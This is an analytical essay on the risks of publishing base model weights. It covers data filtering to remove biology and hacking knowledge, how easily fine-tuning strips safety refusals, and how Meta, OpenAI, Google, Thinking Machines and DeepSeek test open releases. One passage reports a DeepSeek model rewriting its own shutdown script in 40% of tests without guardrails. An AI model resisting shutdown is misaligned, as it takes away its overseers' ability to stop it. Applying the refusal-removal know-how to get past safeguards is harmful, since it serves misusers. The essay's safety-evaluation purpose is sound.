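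A person who can fine-tune a small model could use either version. The base model might be slightly better for producing large amounts of text that passes as human, such as fake reviews or political posts, since research has found that base models predict human behaviour a little better than chat models do. But that research didn't involve trying to deceive anyone, and a chat model given a good writing sample may do just as well.

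For attacking computer systems, an altered chat version, or even an official one, is usually more useful than a base model because the work involves tools and many steps. A possible exception is searching for software flaws on the attacker's own machines, where failed attempts have few consequences and a program can check each result. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group working in a sandbox, but would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

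Yue and colleagues found that base models do comparatively well in mathematics when they get many attempts, so a skilled attacker might use a base model to find a few software flaws that the tuned model would miss. This is a guess, because writing a working exploit may depend on tool use more than mathematics does.

In biology, a base model adds little for someone who wants questions answered, because chat models with their safety tuning removed retain nearly all the measured knowledge. Repeated attempts also help less when checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment. A base model could be more useful to a team that wants to build a specialised biological model by training it on a lot of new text and then doing its own post-training. That team would need money, data and expertise in both biology and machine learning.

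In any field, the most plausible beneficiary of a base release is a team that can do extensive post-training but can't pretrain a comparable model. Few teams fit that description. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b took OpenAI 2.1 million hours of processor time, though a rich state might pretrain its own model. A team this skilled could also easily remove refusals from chat weights, so the base model would mainly save it from working around another developer's tuning. How much effort that saves is hard to measure, whether the work is harmful or honest.

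Releasing base weights could help slightly more misusers when a model is very large and new. Good copies with the safety tuning removed may take a while to appear, whereas the base model is available without trained refusals on the first day. But anyone who can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has much of the equipment needed to remove the tuning, and can rent the rest.

Releasing base weights would add much more risk if the chat weights were better protected. For example, if the extra safety training in Muse Spark Open proved expensive to undo, publishing the base model beside it would help even moderately skilled misusers, who could add simple instruction following to the base model for a modest sum and never face the refusals.

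## Removing dangerous knowledge before a base model is released

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data could make a base model safer, along with the chat version and every altered copy made from it. In terms of FAR.AI's safety-gap measure, safety tuning lowers a model's compliance with harmful requests, which a misuser can easily restore, while filtering lowers its accuracy about dangerous topics.

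Filtering could therefore preserve much of the benefit of publishing base weights while avoiding much of the risk. Researchers and companies would get an untuned model, and someone who removed the refusals from the chat version would recover less of the dangerous knowledge. So far, there is good evidence that filtering works for one area of biology in small models, but much weaker evidence that it works for hacking.

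### How filtering works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process in detail. The researchers, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions of it.

A developer first defines the knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues chose the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless in themselves and stand in for knowledge that would be unsafe to test in public.

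The next step is to score the documents. The researchers had another language model list key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then searched the training data for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then judge the rest by their meaning. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

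The developer then removes or replaces the flagged documents. The stronger of the two filters skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final stage similar to mid-training. The weaker filter used the classifier in that final stage and removed only 4.96%, because the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. The cleared documents replaced the rejected ones.

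All the models trained on 550 billion tokens. Those given filtered data saw some text twice to reach that total, so a lower score could not be due simply to less training.

Testing was harder than it sounds, because anyone who always picks the longest answer in WMDP-Bio gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a second test that never shows the model the list of options. It measures how surprising the model finds each answer $a$, made up of $n$ tokens, after the question $q$:

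$$\text{perplexity}(a \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\right)$$

The answer with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. Dividing by $n$ keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long.

On this second test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model, but not as low as models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

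A hypothetical example shows why filters discard so much. Suppose that 100,000 documents out of 100 million contain dangerous knowledge, and that a filter catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags 8% of the harmless documents. It would remove about 8.1 million documents, only about 1% of them dangerous, and would miss 1,000 dangerous ones.

Whether those 1,000 matter may depend on the model. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering. They also warn that a developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

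### How well the protection lasts

The filtered models remained resistant through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter was meant to remove. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. Resistance to fine-tuning matters a great deal for a base model because most people who download one intend to train it further.

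Still, 10,000 steps is a modest attack. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. The adversary in OpenAI's gpt-oss test had millions of dollars to spend, and the Swallow team used 400 billion tokens to adapt gpt-oss to Japanese. An attacker with those resources might well restore the missing knowledge, but could run out of suitable text, since the 305 million tokens in each run already required two passes through the researchers' whole collection.

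Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

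The researchers point out that someone able to find the right document could read it without a model's help. That is reassuring about single facts, but less so about an agent that can search for hundreds of papers and combine them. Much of gpt-oss's improvement in OpenAI's biology tests came from giving it a browser. Filtering the base model would make searching for and combining papers this way slower and less reliable, especially where nobody has published the answer in one place, but would not prevent it.

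O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed these versions into the last stage of training. This didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the questions.

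### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used pretraining mainly to change how a model behaves. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens of text. They then turned some of the harmful material into about 100 billion tokens of new training data. One dataset, RefuseWeb, contains harmful requests written as conversations that end in a refusal. Another, Moral Education, contains harmful web text rewritten as teaching material that explains the context.

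The researchers also inserted tags into the pretraining text to mark unsafe passages. Once a model has learned what the tags mean, it can be steered away from generating such text. If the weights are open, whoever runs the model decides whether to apply that steering.

The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters, and Maini and colleagues describe its base version as "natively-safe". Their method cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. They also tested the base model before any instruction tuning, which developers rarely report doing.

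SafeLM and the *Deep Ignorance* models protect against different things. A filtered model that complies with a dangerous biology question can give little useful information, while SafeLM may be able to answer but is trained to refuse. Trained refusal is probably the easier protection to remove. In a review of the research, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can build a lasting safeguard into a model, but that filtering aimed at toxicity or refusals does not. O'Brien and Casper worked on both the review and *Deep Ignorance*, so they are partly judging their own method, but their conclusion agrees with the evidence on how easily refusals can be removed.

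SafeLM's approach is still useful for honest users. A company that builds a product on a base model trained this way is less likely to get harmful output by accident, and the model keeps more knowledge of harmful subjects than one trained without material on them.

### Why biology may suit filtering better than hacking

Thinking Machines hypothesises that some dangerous abilities don't appear just because a model becomes more intelligent. Much of biology consists of specific findings, such as which conditions and reagents made an experiment work. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily work them out by reasoning. Leaving those documents out of the training data should therefore keep the model from learning the findings, with little loss of general intelligence.

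Hacking depends more on general skill. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding of code whether the aim is to exploit or repair it, so a developer that wants to sell a good programming model can't remove that understanding. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence among the unsolved problems of filtering.

A model also has more chances to relearn hacking than dangerous biology, because a computer can quickly check thousands of attempts at a hacking exercise, while work in biology can seldom be checked that fast. Reinforcement learning might therefore rebuild the hacking skill without any of the removed documents.

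Even in biology, a narrow filter may fail. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a niche scientific topic has not produced the lasting protection that removing a whole field has. A model may be able to infer a small amount of missing knowledge from related material, but removing more makes the model less useful to honest users. This is awkward for developers, who would prefer to remove a few thousand dangerous papers and keep the rest of virology.

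OpenAI filtered half of the biology material out of gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology as a similar model. This result is discouraging, and Casper and colleagues count it as a filter that didn't work. It doesn't show that filtering can't work in large models, because the remaining half may have been far more than gpt-oss needed to learn the subject. The *Deep Ignorance* filters removed nearly everything they could identify.

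Another possible explanation is that a capable model can re-derive what it never read. Thinking Machines acknowledges this risk. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data, and they ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from documents that passed a filter. The gpt-oss result is equally consistent with re-derivation and with an incomplete filter. To tell the two apart, a developer would need to train large models with filters of different strictness. If scores stopped falling even as stricter filters removed more text, re-derivation would be the likely reason.

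The *Deep Ignorance* models are too weak to settle whether a model can reason its way to facts filtered out of its training data. The researchers stopped training their unfiltered model once it scored 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, only four points more than it could get by always choosing the longest answer. A model that small has little ability to make such inferences.

### Chinese developers remove hacking data

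Developers have filtered pretraining data for years but disclosed little about it. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned removing harmful content, but none had specified exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

In the autumn of 2026 three Chinese companies announced that they had limited their new models' hacking skills by changing the training data.

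| Developer and model | Announced | What the developer removed | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 24 | Cyber-related training data and reinforcement-learning tasks | Promised by November 4 |
| Tencent, Hy4 | November 4 | Material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing | Promised within days |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | November 16 | Data meant to improve attack skills | Closed |

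Moonshot gave the most useful evidence. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restricted model failed twice as often but still succeeded at about four in five tasks and beat its predecessor.

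This result comes from a model more than 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, and it supports the view that hacking ability is hard to filter out. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, and most of its hacking ability remained with them. The company says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot's test also doesn't isolate the effect of filtering pretraining text, which matters most for a base release. The company removed reinforcement-learning tasks as well, and the 9.5-point drop combines the two effects. If most of the drop came from the missing tasks, a base model from the same pretraining would be hardly safer than an unfiltered one, and a skilled team could add tasks of its own. A developer could measure the effect of filtering by testing the filtered and unfiltered models before post-training,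 and again after giving both the same further training in hacking.

Tencent named the subjects it removed. In a statement carried by Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company says it recognises the risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities and wants a more responsible approach to training and open release. In its announcement, Tencent says it trained Hy4 on defensive security data and promises to release system cards, which report safety tests, along with the weights. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters reporting, adds that the defensive work includes finding vulnerabilities and helping to fix them. Tencent's testers found no sign that Hy4 raised the risk of hacking or made harmful biological experiments much easier.

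Tencent published the weights of a related model, Hy4 flash, on November 18, two days after offering it through its apps and cloud service, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026). Two days of hosted use is too short to learn much about misuse, so any filtering meant to prevent harm from Hy4 flash has to work without that evidence.

Alibaba made a similar choice about training data for Qwen4-Max, whose weights it has not released. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the company kept data on finding and fixing software flaws, removed data aimed at teaching attack skills, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

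*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) presents Alibaba's and Tencent's measures as ways to reduce the risk of releasing open weights. For Alibaba, that would apply to later models. It plans to open smaller models based on the same technologies as Qwen4-Max, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*. Whether these are safer as base models will depend on whether Alibaba also uses the filtered data for them, which sharing an architecture with Qwen4-Max doesn't guarantee.

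### What honest users lose

A biology filter most obviously hurts biologists. *Deep Ignorance* found no damage to unrelated abilities, but its test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap so heavily with the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. The result therefore doesn't cover the people most likely to need that knowledge. For example, WMDP-Bio includes a category on viral vector research, and doctors use viral vectors in gene therapy.

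A biologist can give a filtered model the relevant papers along with each question, and the open-book results suggest that this works well. Retraining the model is harder, because a hospital laboratory would meet the same resistance that hinders a misuser for 10,000 steps. For these users, filtering therefore reduces the freedom to customise that makes base weights attractive.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this problem for hosted models. The provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers only when a trusted user is asking. Once people can download the weights, the developer no longer has that control, although whoever holds the papers could still decide who gets access to them.

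Security teams lose more from the removal of hacking data, because they do much of the same work as attackers. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems before a criminal does, and analysts reverse-engineer malicious software to learn how it works. Tencent removed material on both. Moonshot itself argues that open models help more organisations inspect their software, including old systems that get little attention. If a filter weakens that help and attackers can still use the model for four-fifths of the tasks, it may do more harm than good. Filtering would be easier to justify if it mostly reduced the model's ability to write exploits and left its ability to find flaws intact, but Moonshot's single score combines the two, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

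People who build classifiers for harmful content also worry that a model may not recognise abuse it has rarely seen, which is why Meta filtered Llama 2's data only lightly. This worry is strongest for hate speech, where a model needs many examples of how a phrase is used to learn what it means. It seems less serious for technical subjects. As Thinking Machines notes, OpenAI built its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers, which judge text against a written policy, from gpt-oss. The reduced biology data in gpt-oss's training did not prevent this. A classifier is also given the suspect text, and filtered models can use information they are given. Circuit breaking might harm such a classifier more than filtering does, since it interferes with reading dangerous text at all.

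A developer could serve these groups by keeping an unfiltered version for vetted users and publishing the filtered base for everyone else. Pretraining a large model twice would be very expensive, so the developer would probably save money by training the filtered model first and then continuing to pretrain a private copy on the removed documents. It would have to check that the copy had learned them properly. Moonshot already has a version of K3.1 Pro without the restrictions, or something close to it, which it used for its comparison and could offer to security teams through a monitored service.

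## Whether developers' safety frameworks assess base and tuned releases separately

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and the results that would stop or limit a release. Some of these frameworks now treat downloadable weights differently from a hosted model. But none of the main developers of open models appears to have reported testing a base model separately for severe risks.

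The lack of a separate assessment for the base model is harmless if tests of the chat version also cover the base model. They often do, but this depends on which version the developer tested and what the developer removed before testing.

### Four versions to test

| Version tested | What the test measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chat version with service-level safeguards | What a user of the hosted service can get | Anything a downloader can do without the filters |
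| Chat version without those safeguards | What someone gets by running the downloaded weights unchanged | Abilities hidden behind trained refusals |
| Helpful-only or worst-case fine-tuned variant | What a misuser can get after removing refusals, and perhaps after training for harm | What attackers could do with better data or methods than the testers had |
| Base checkpoint | What the pretrained weights can do before post-training | Abilities the testers fail to draw out of a model that doesn't follow instructions |

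Test results can differ greatly depending on which version is assessed. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI published tests of whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script, both with the provider's guardrails and without them, as in the downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model did so 40% of the time without the guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

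Sometimes the filters add little protection. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, attacks meant to get hacking help from the model succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark alone and 8.2% of the time against Meta AI, the assistant built on it.

Trained refusals can also distort results. Meta left Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model, out of its comparison of chemical and biological abilities because the model refused so many of the questions. A low score would have reflected Anthropic's safety training more than the model's knowledge. Similarly, a developer that tests its own chat model with the refusals still in place may wrongly conclude from a low score that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

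The next table shows which versions developers have described testing for severe risks.

| Model | Framework | Version tested for severe risks | Base weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | None published at the time | Not specified, but almost certainly a chat version | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Frontier AI Framework | Not specified for weapons and hacking | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Chat version without safeguards for abilities, with them for refusals | No |
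| Meta, Muse Glimmer | Outside the same framework's definition of frontier AI, but assessed anyway | Released version for chemistry and biology; other ratings inferred | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework | Not specified in the announcement | No |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Preparedness Framework | Chat version, helpful-only variant and worst-case variants | No |
| Google, Gemma 3 | Frontier Safety Framework | Instruction-tuned version without filters | Yes |
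| Thinking Machines, Inkling | General approach, with a detailed framework promised | Released version and helpful-only variants | Not covered in the assessment |
| DeepSeek, future models | Systemic risk policy of December 2026 | Model without service-level safeguards, for open release | Yes for V4 |

OpenAI and Thinking Machines describe the most demanding tests, but neither tested a base model. Meta and Google published base weights for Llama and Gemma 3 after tests that apparently focused on the chat versions.

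### Meta's tests of Llama

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before it had a public safety framework. Its paper on the Llama 3 models describes two studies of serious misuse. In one, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking challenges, first without the model and then with it. In the other, pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a collection of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either study.

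Participants in such a study need a model that can converse and use tools, so they almost certainly used a chat version. That was a sensible way to measure how much a novice gains, but the people most likely to choose base weights would train the model further before using it, and neither study included anyone doing that.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. It rated models as moderate, high or critical risk. Meta committed not to release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and to stop developing a critical-risk model if it could not make the model safer. The rating depended partly on how Meta planned to deploy the model, so a base release could in principle have had its own rating.

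The framework was two months old when Meta released Llama 4 in base and chat versions. The model card describes expert-designed tests on chemical and biological weapons and tests of automated hacking, and reports its conclusions for the Llama 4 family as a whole. For child safety, Meta specified that its experts had assessed the post-trained model. It gave no separate risk rating for the base weights of Scout or Maverick.

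Meta published a preparedness report on Code World Model, another paired release, under its safety framework. The report could have assessed the base and tuned versions separately, but it gave a single verdict for several sets of weights, concluding that the model added no frontier risks beyond those already present elsewhere. That may well have been right for all of them, since the model had only 32 billion parameters and stronger open models existed, but the report does not make that argument.

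### Muse Spark, closed and then open

By April 2026 Meta was using a new policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers the risk that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system (loss of control). Meta tested Muse Spark's abilities on the model without the surrounding service ("as-is") and ran most of its refusal tests on the deployed system.

Meta's rating of Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk depended on the safeguards in the service. Meta judged that the model without mitigations met its threshold for high risk, because the company could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to an attack. It then added refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent malicious use, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. With these in place, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and launched the model inside Meta AI.

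A download would include only the refusals. In the same report, Meta notes that its content policy applies "identically to research checkpoints and the production system", but that policy defines what counts as a bad answer without assessing how risky a research checkpoint would be if other people could use it.

Six months later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which comes from a later version of the same model. Meta writes in its announcement that it evaluated the model under a third policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report. In the announcement, Meta doesn't specify whether testers removed the additional safety training before measuring what the model could do.

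Meta went from relying partly on monitoring to releasing a related model without monitoring. It may have considered the additional safety training a sufficient mitigation, but that would be a weak basis for an open release unless Meta also showed that the training was hard to remove. Meta's new framework may also set different thresholds.

A better justification would be that similar abilities were already publicly available. Meta's figures partly support this. The table combines scores from the Muse Spark report with those in Muse Glimmer's model card, where Meta included Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from Moonshot, for context.

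| Test, % correct | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT, molecular biology | 54.4 | 58.9 | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 |
| HPCT, human pathogens | 55.7 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 |
| VCT, virology problems | 49.7 | 48.0 | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| WMDP, biology | 88.4 | 89.1 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 85.6 | 84.2 | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 |
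| ProtocolQA, laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 81.9 | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 |

Kimi K3 beat the original Muse Spark on three of six tests and lost on the other three. Meta also ran private tests of the practical obstacles that usually stop an attacker. An open model that Meta did not name scored 56.3 on the biological part, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3.

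These comparisons are limited because Meta published the two sets of scores months apart and may have used different settings, and because Muse Spark Open is newer than the model in the table. Still, a company seeing these scores could reasonably conclude that another open release would add little risk in biology. The same reasoning would apply to the base weights if they were no more useful for misuse than the chat weights.

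### Ratings inherited from a stronger model

A different difficulty with Muse Glimmer is that much of its assessment came from another model. Meta says in the *Muse Glimmer 30B* model card that the model falls outside the Advanced AI Scaling Framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas.

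Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Glimmer itself. The model scored about as well as others of its size and below Kimi K3 on all six tests in the table. Meta's tests of practical obstacles also gave a rating of moderate or lower. Meta inferred the cybersecurity and loss of control ratings from Muse Spark's, reasoning that Glimmer was broadly weaker than Muse Spark.

This is a fair argument about abilities, since a weaker model probably can't carry out an attack that a stronger one can't. But Meta also based Muse Spark's cybersecurity rating on the model's low compliance with misuse requests, and described its own monitoring for cyber misuse as an additional compensating control. That monitoring doesn't cover someone running Glimmer at home. The inference probably still holds, because Meta's main reason for the rating was a large gap between what Muse Spark could do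 and what the threat scenarios required, but it would become less reliable as that gap closed.

Meta tested some ordinary uses of Glimmer with filters on its prompts and replies. It treated those as tests of a complete system and measured the model's own abilities with separate benchmarks. This distinction is useful to companies that build products on Glimmer.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. In its 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, Google adopted the rule of thumb that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones. It kept its most detailed tests for models that might pose a heightened risk.

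Google ran its general safety tests on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, without filters. Because the models had improved in science, it also tested their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and found it low. Google published the pretrained versions at the same time. Multiple-choice tests are among the easiest to run on a base model, so a separate result for the pretrained versions would have taken very little work.

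A chat version's rating applies less well to its base model than a large model's rating does to a smaller one. A developer could exempt a base model as "less capable" than its chat version, but further training can correct much of that weakness. A small model's lack of virology knowledge is harder to correct. A framework that exempts weaker models should therefore judge a base model by what a skilled team could turn it into.

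### Tests without refusals

OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both tried to measure what their open models can do when they don't refuse requests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which applied to gpt-oss, calls for capability tests on a model that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons, even if the company has to train a separate variant. For gpt-oss, OpenAI went further by testing worst-case variants. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even these variants did not reach the High threshold.

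OpenAI had an easier task than a developer planning a paired release. It was publishing only the chat version, so it did not need to assess whether its base checkpoint would allow something the fine-tuned variants did not.

Thinking Machines used a smaller version of the same method for Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its internal tests had three parts. The first measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it. The second covered direct requests for harmful material and misuse of the models as agents. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking innocent ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three parts, the models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

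Four outside organisations also had early access:

| Tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, judged against Thinking Machines' rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, awareness of being tested, and sabotage |

Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no abilities in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find that Inkling's were meaningfully weaker than its rivals'.

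Thinking Machines then fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking, because "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard", a reason that applies to every open release. These helpful-only variants gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to other open models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether Inkling might make existing abilities easier to use, for example by accepting images and audio and being easy to customise.

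Accessibility is a useful addition to such an assessment, and it would mostly count in a base model's favour, since novices find base models harder to use. The assessment has two weaknesses. Thinking Machines published conclusions without scores, so readers can't see how close the models came to a limit. Training a model to stop refusing is also a milder attack than OpenAI's, which tried to add ability as well.

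### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek has written the most explicit rules for open weights. On December 3, 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, in which it restates its commitment to open weights and sets conditions for publishing them. According to ChinaTechNews, each channel needs its own approval, so clearing a model for the company's website and API does not clear it for download.

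The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each area, DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones. A model with modest general abilities can therefore be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing weights |
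|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, mitigations, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The same committee's approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines |

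According to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), DeepSeek must test every model intended for open release without service-level safeguards, whatever its tier. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek could use its ability to substitute another version to publish a chat model and hold back its base. But the detailed accounts of the policy don't describe a separate rule for base checkpoints. They divide releases by channel, and base and chat weights would go through the same channel.

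A model tested without guardrails may still refuse requests. According to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), DeepSeek treats safety training inside the model and guardrails around the service as separate layers. Switching off the guardrails therefore leaves the trained refusals in place. This reproduces what an ordinary downloader gets, but does not go as far as OpenAI's test.

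Whether refusals are active during testing could affect a model's tier. Suppose a hypothetical model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks with its refusals active and 70% once someone removes them. If the best open rival completes 50%, the first result puts the model in L1 and the second in L2 or higher. The base version of such a model might score closer to 70% after a little instruction training. DeepSeek may well remove refusals when it measures ability, but the published accounts don't make this clear.

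*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Beijing News, 2026) lists three things testers must establish: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available mitigations reduce the risk enough. The second is hard to assess for a base model. A chat model's tendency to deceive or resist shutdown depends heavily on the character that post-training gave it. But a base model can continue a story about either an honest assistant or a treacherous one, so its tendencies depend much more on the prompt and any later training.

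For L2 models, DeepSeek's policy prioritizes mitigations that remain effective after publication, and this part of the policy would help with base releases. By that standard, pretraining data filtering is better than refusals or service filters. Zhidongxi reports that the policy includes strict cleaning and filtering of pretraining data, but doesn't report how much data DeepSeek removes or how it checks the result.

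DeepSeek also requires its assessors to record the marginal and cumulative contribution of a release, which partly addresses the worry that many small increases in danger add up to a large one. The L1 limit still rises whenever anyone, including DeepSeek, publishes a stronger open model, but the red lines are meant to stay fixed. DeepSeek based them on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that, according to 观察者网, defines risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the abilities that enable it.

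Much depends on judgement inside DeepSeek. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, law, models and products, and can invite outside experts. The people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has set no fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins.

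DeepSeek promises to state in each model card that it evaluated the model, summarise the results and explain why it released the model. For a paired release, the value of that statement would depend on whether DeepSeek gives the base its own card or treats the pair as one model. DeepSeek also relies on licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the same harms, but it mainly uses the MIT licence, which doesn't list any forbidden uses.

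The policy's status is unclear. On December 4, 观察者网 found that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website, and relied on copies others had saved. The next day the Russian security site SecurityLab, in *Даже DeepSeek испугалась собственных нейросетей* (2026), described a 14-page policy with the same three tiers and linked to a file at a different address on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek may have replaced the original with a revised version, or the longer file may be a translation. Neither outlet suggested that DeepSeek has abandoned the rules.

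### When a test of the chat version covers the base

For most models and most misusers, a good worst-case test of the chat version also covers the base model, because an altered chat version is usually the more dangerous of the two. Testing a base model on its own could make it seem safer than it is, since it might fail tasks it could do after a few hours of instruction training.

Testing the ordinary chat version with its refusals intact gives much less assurance about the base model, because it measures the effect of refusal training that the base model never had. Adding service-level safeguards to the test makes the result even less relevant.

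The size of the safety margin also matters. Let $T$ be the score at which a developer would refuse to publish, and $E_{\text{test}}$ the score of its worst-case chat variant. Let $\delta$ be the most by which a base model could exceed that variant after a misuser has worked on it. The chat test is enough if

$$\delta < T - E_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose the limit is 0.60 and the worst-case variant scores 0.40. The base model would have to score 0.20 higher than the variant to reach the limit, which is unlikely if the two share the same knowledge. If the variant scores 0.57, a difference of 0.03 would be enough, and the developer should test the base model directly. DeepSeek's requirement of a documented margin for L3 models could work this way if its assessors allowed for the difference between checkpoints.

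Usually $\delta$ is zero or negative. It is most likely to be positive when a developer has protected the chat weights unusually well. If testers cannot undo the additional safety training in a model like Muse Spark Open after a month of trying, they will report a low worst-case score. That score would be accurate for the chat version but could badly understate the risk of the base model, which never had the training. The same applies to circuit breaking. Tests of the chat version become less informative about the base model as such protection improves.

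Base weights could also be a better starting point for extensive further training, as the Swallow team's experience with gpt-oss suggests. A worst-case test that includes only brief fine-tuning therefore leaves out the misusers who would find base weights most useful.

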